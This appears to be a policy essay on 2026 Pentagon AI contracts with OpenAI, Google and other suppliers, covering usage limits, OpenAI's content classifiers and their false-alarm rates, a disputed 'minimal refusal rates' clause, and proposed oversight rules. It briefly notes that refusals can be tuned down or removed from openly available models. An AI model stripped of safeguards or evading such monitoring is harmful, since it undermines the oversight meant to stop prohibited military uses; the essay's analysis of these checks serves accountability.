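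Trump's June order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, bars suppliers from disabling a deployed model without approval, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, so a supplier that wants to withdraw might now have to keep its model running. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) explains that the order also directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the administration's policy. A supplier that objected often could therefore lose its contract.

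### Safeguards that OpenAI runs

OpenAI relies less on these legal rights than on controlling the system itself. It has described three safeguards:

- The models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other equipment in the field.
- Classifiers, which are programs that recognise particular kinds of content, check whether the Pentagon is crossing the red lines. OpenAI runs and updates them.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the military use the models, and cleared safety researchers are involved.

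OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon itself. This is plausible for a drone that must keep flying after an enemy jams its radio link. But much of the work of choosing targets happens at headquarters. Tillipman cites another Washington Post report, which described Claude generating proposed targets for the Iran campaign on classified networks. A model in a data centre can therefore help decide whom the military attacks, and OpenAI's published terms don't prohibit this if a person approves each strike.

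Classifiers could do what a contract cannot, which is to stop a request before the model answers it. Their weakness is false alarms. The Pentagon has reported that its staff wrote tens of millions of prompts in five months. Thirty million would be about 200,000 a day. Suppose that OpenAI's models received that many and that 20 of them crossed a red line. If a classifier caught 90% of those 20 and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the rest, the daily total would be:

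(20 × 0.9) + (199,980 × 0.005) ≈ 18 + 1,000 = 1,018 flagged requests.

Fewer than 2% of the flagged requests would be real violations. If the classifier blocked everything it flagged, about 1,000 lawful requests a day would fail. If it only alerted OpenAI's cleared staff, they would have to read more than 1,000 classified requests a day, after the model had already answered them.

Security clearances may also keep the staff from telling colleagues about a violation, as with Microsoft's and Google's work in Israel. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that under the February contract OpenAI's engineers can work in combat commands to help personnel set up and use the system. They would be well placed to see misuse, but their main task would be to make the system useful to the personnel whose misuse they might see.

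The same contract has a section called "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it, so it is unclear whether it gives OpenAI strong powers of inspection or very few. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received on Google and xAI, but those papers did not include the two companies' agreements for classified networks, which may or may not contain one.

### If a safeguard blocks a lawful request

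The published terms allow the Pentagon all lawful uses, but OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards. Tillipman asks which provision would prevail if a filter blocked a lawful use.

At first the filter would block the officer from getting an answer, but after that the Pentagon would have the advantage. Hegseth's January memorandum told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might get in the way of lawful military work. That wording can cover a model's refusals as well as the terms of its supplier's contract. The appeals court's September ruling against Anthropic strengthened the Pentagon's position, because it apparently treated training a model to refuse, even when openly disclosed, as a possible security risk.

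Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also predicted that at least one rival, probably xAI, would offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

OpenAI's discretion thus gives it leverage over the Pentagon only to the extent that its models are hard to replace. Replacing a supplier's models was hard in early 2026, when the Pentagon took months to prepare to move its work off Claude. Switching should be easier now that several suppliers have agreements for the same networks.

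### "Minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 The Intercept published contract records it obtained by suing the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a clause in a document labelled P00003 that required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The document defines these as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A separate document that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version of P00003.

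OpenAI says it never agreed to the phrase. By its account, the document was a Pentagon draft, OpenAI rejected the wording, and the Pentagon removed it before the two sides signed.

The Pentagon's account changed several times:

1. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed contract.
2. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard this because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.
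3. A Pentagon official suggested that the document might be a draft but was unsure what it was. He promised a full explanation, then stopped replying.
4. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version and that the "correct document" would follow, without giving a date.
5. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was labelled a draft. OpenAI's explanation could still be true, because an office handling hundreds of pages might release the wrong file. The final text would show whether it is, but the government redacted the passage under the same heading in the contract of 27 February. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason for some caution about its framing, but not about the documents.

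Both sides' explanations imply that the Pentagon asked for the wording "minimal refusal rates". The request may have been partly innocent, since ordinary models refuse a great deal of legitimate military work. The public version of ChatGPT, for example, declined to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. But the wording covers correct refusals as well as mistaken ones. A better contract would require a low refusal rate for permitted requests and a high rate for prohibited ones.

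A developer can make a model refuse fewer requests for a particular customer, and others can remove refusals from a model whose files are openly available. So even if a contract names a familiar model, the military's version may not refuse what the public version refuses.

### Google's pledge and its contract

In 2018 Google pledged not to offer AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025, and five months later signed a prototype agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. OpenAI had dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024. Both bans were company policies, so the companies could change them on their own. Changing a pledge in a contract would at least have required the customer's agreement.

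Google extended its work to classified networks on 27 April 2026. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported that a Pentagon official had confirmed the deal. More than 560 Google employees had published a letter the same day urging the company to refuse such work, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*.

Google has not published the contract. What is known of its wording comes from the news site The Information, whose report Reuters relayed.

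| | OpenAI (published by the company) | Google (reported by The Information) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | Banned where a rule requires human control | "Should not" be used without appropriate human oversight; the limit includes choosing targets |
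| Safety filters | OpenAI keeps control | Google must help adjust them at the government's request |
| Power over operations | Not mentioned in the published clauses | No right to "control or veto" lawful decisions |

Google's weapons clause is broader than OpenAI's in one way, because it covers target selection and does not depend on another rule requiring human control. But its "should not" is weaker than "shall not", and a court might read it as a statement of hope. The phrase about human oversight can also be read as applying to both weapons and surveillance, which would allow mass surveillance of Americans as long as somebody supervised it. A Google spokesperson described the company's commitment in almost the same words, so the ambiguity is probably not a reporting error.

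Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised Google's Pentagon deal as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). That is a fair description of the reported text. The term on safety filters may matter more than the wording of the limits. OpenAI says it could refuse if the government asked it to relax a filter, whereas Google would have to help.

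In February 2026, Google left a Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Google knew what the product was for and could leave without breaking a contract. It will rarely know as much about a particular use of a general-purpose model once the model is running on a classified network. Other competitors could continue with the challenge, so Google's departure does not show that the Pentagon built fewer drones.

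### The agreements of 1 May

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon named seven companies that would deploy AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. It added Oracle later that day, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The companies provide different things. Nvidia mainly makes chips, and Oracle rents out computing. Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, had not yet released an AI model to the public.

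The Pentagon disclosed that the agreements allow "lawful operational use" but published none of the contracts. Warren wrote to Hegseth on 6 July that Congress had received no meaningful details despite earlier requests. She asked for the full terms and any differences between the companies' terms, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies terms it had denied Anthropic. She also asked how the Pentagon checks the accuracy of targets that AI suggests.

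The Pentagon said that having several suppliers would keep it from depending on one. This is sensible procurement, particularly after its trouble replacing Claude. It also weakens every supplier's leverage, because if one model's safeguards block an officer's request, the officer may be able to try another model. The strictest safeguard on the network would then protect very little, unless the suppliers agreed on a common minimum or the law set one.

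### Rules from outside the contracts

A change to civilian procurement could go further than the Pentagon's contracts. By March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for many federal agencies, had proposed but not adopted a clause to stop AI systems from refusing tasks because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The clause would limit what a supplier's filters could block as well as what its contract could prohibit. It would also apply to agencies that handle taxes, benefits and immigration cases, where an AI system's refusal might protect people not covered by a limit on military surveillance.

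Congress has so far added more reporting requirements than restrictions. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell the relevant committees within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09. It also orders a common framework for assessing the military's AI models, but the Pentagon doesn't have to finish assessing its major systems until January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that "major" means at least 500 users a year, which could leave out a powerful system that a small targeting team uses.

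The draft of the 2027 act that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed in June is more demanding. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon would keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft also encourages the Pentagon to make the most of these technologies, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in rival Democratic bills.

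The draft would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository would help people learn about unreliable models, but it might not record misuse, because a model that does what an officer asks has not failed.

Both drafts rely on human judgement, which is hard to define. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" that guarantees the operator at least a few seconds to consider each decision. Compliance would be easy to check from the records, but five seconds gives the operator very little time to notice, for example, that a building on the screen is a school.

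By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the act, but the Senate's version was still a committee draft, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The House committee's summer draft was less detailed and directed the Pentagon to update its weapons policy within a year. In October a bipartisan group of senators also proposed reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

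### Influence from the inside

OpenAI defends its agreement by arguing that the military needs good AI and will be safer with a supplier that keeps its safeguards. It also argues that decisions about defence should come from cooperation between AI companies and a democratic government.

Some evidence supports the first argument. The March amendment improved the contract within days, and OpenAI could not have achieved that without being a party to the contract. OpenAI also got the Pentagon to remove the words "minimal refusal rates", if its account of the records is true. The 2025 agreements give all four AI companies regular access to officials through briefings, joint exercises and advice on strategy. Google was to lead seminars on using AI responsibly.

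But the amendment followed public protests, and OpenAI says it removed the phrase on refusals before signing. Neither case shows that a supplier can restrain the military once its model is in use. The Pentagon also formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk days after OpenAI had told the government not to. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, sees a conflict of interest in letting companies forecast the risks of their own products for the Pentagon. A company that depends on a contract has a reason to understate risks that could threaten that contract.

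The democratic argument is stronger as an objection to company vetoes than as a defence of these contracts. Khlaaf, who is no ally of the Pentagon, also worries that private companies are making wartime decisions that should be the state's. But Congress is part of the state, and Warren's letter suggests that its members have not seen the terms. Legislators can hardly correct a contract or fill its gaps if the Pentagon keeps it from them.

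None of the suppliers has announced that it blocked a prohibited military request, reported a violation or suspended service over one. This could mean that the military complied fully, that filters blocked requests in secret, or that nobody noticed misuse. The companies may not know which. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. OpenAI should be able to learn more about how its own models are used, because it runs the classifiers. It could publish how many requests they block each year without revealing any operation.

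A better test could be run without waiting for misuse. An inspector with a security clearance and no ties to the supplier could send the deployed system 200 requests that break the contract's terms, mixed with 200 similar requests that comply. The percentage of each group that the system refused would show whether the safeguards can distinguish prohibited requests from permitted ones, and the Pentagon could publish both percentages without disclosing the requests.
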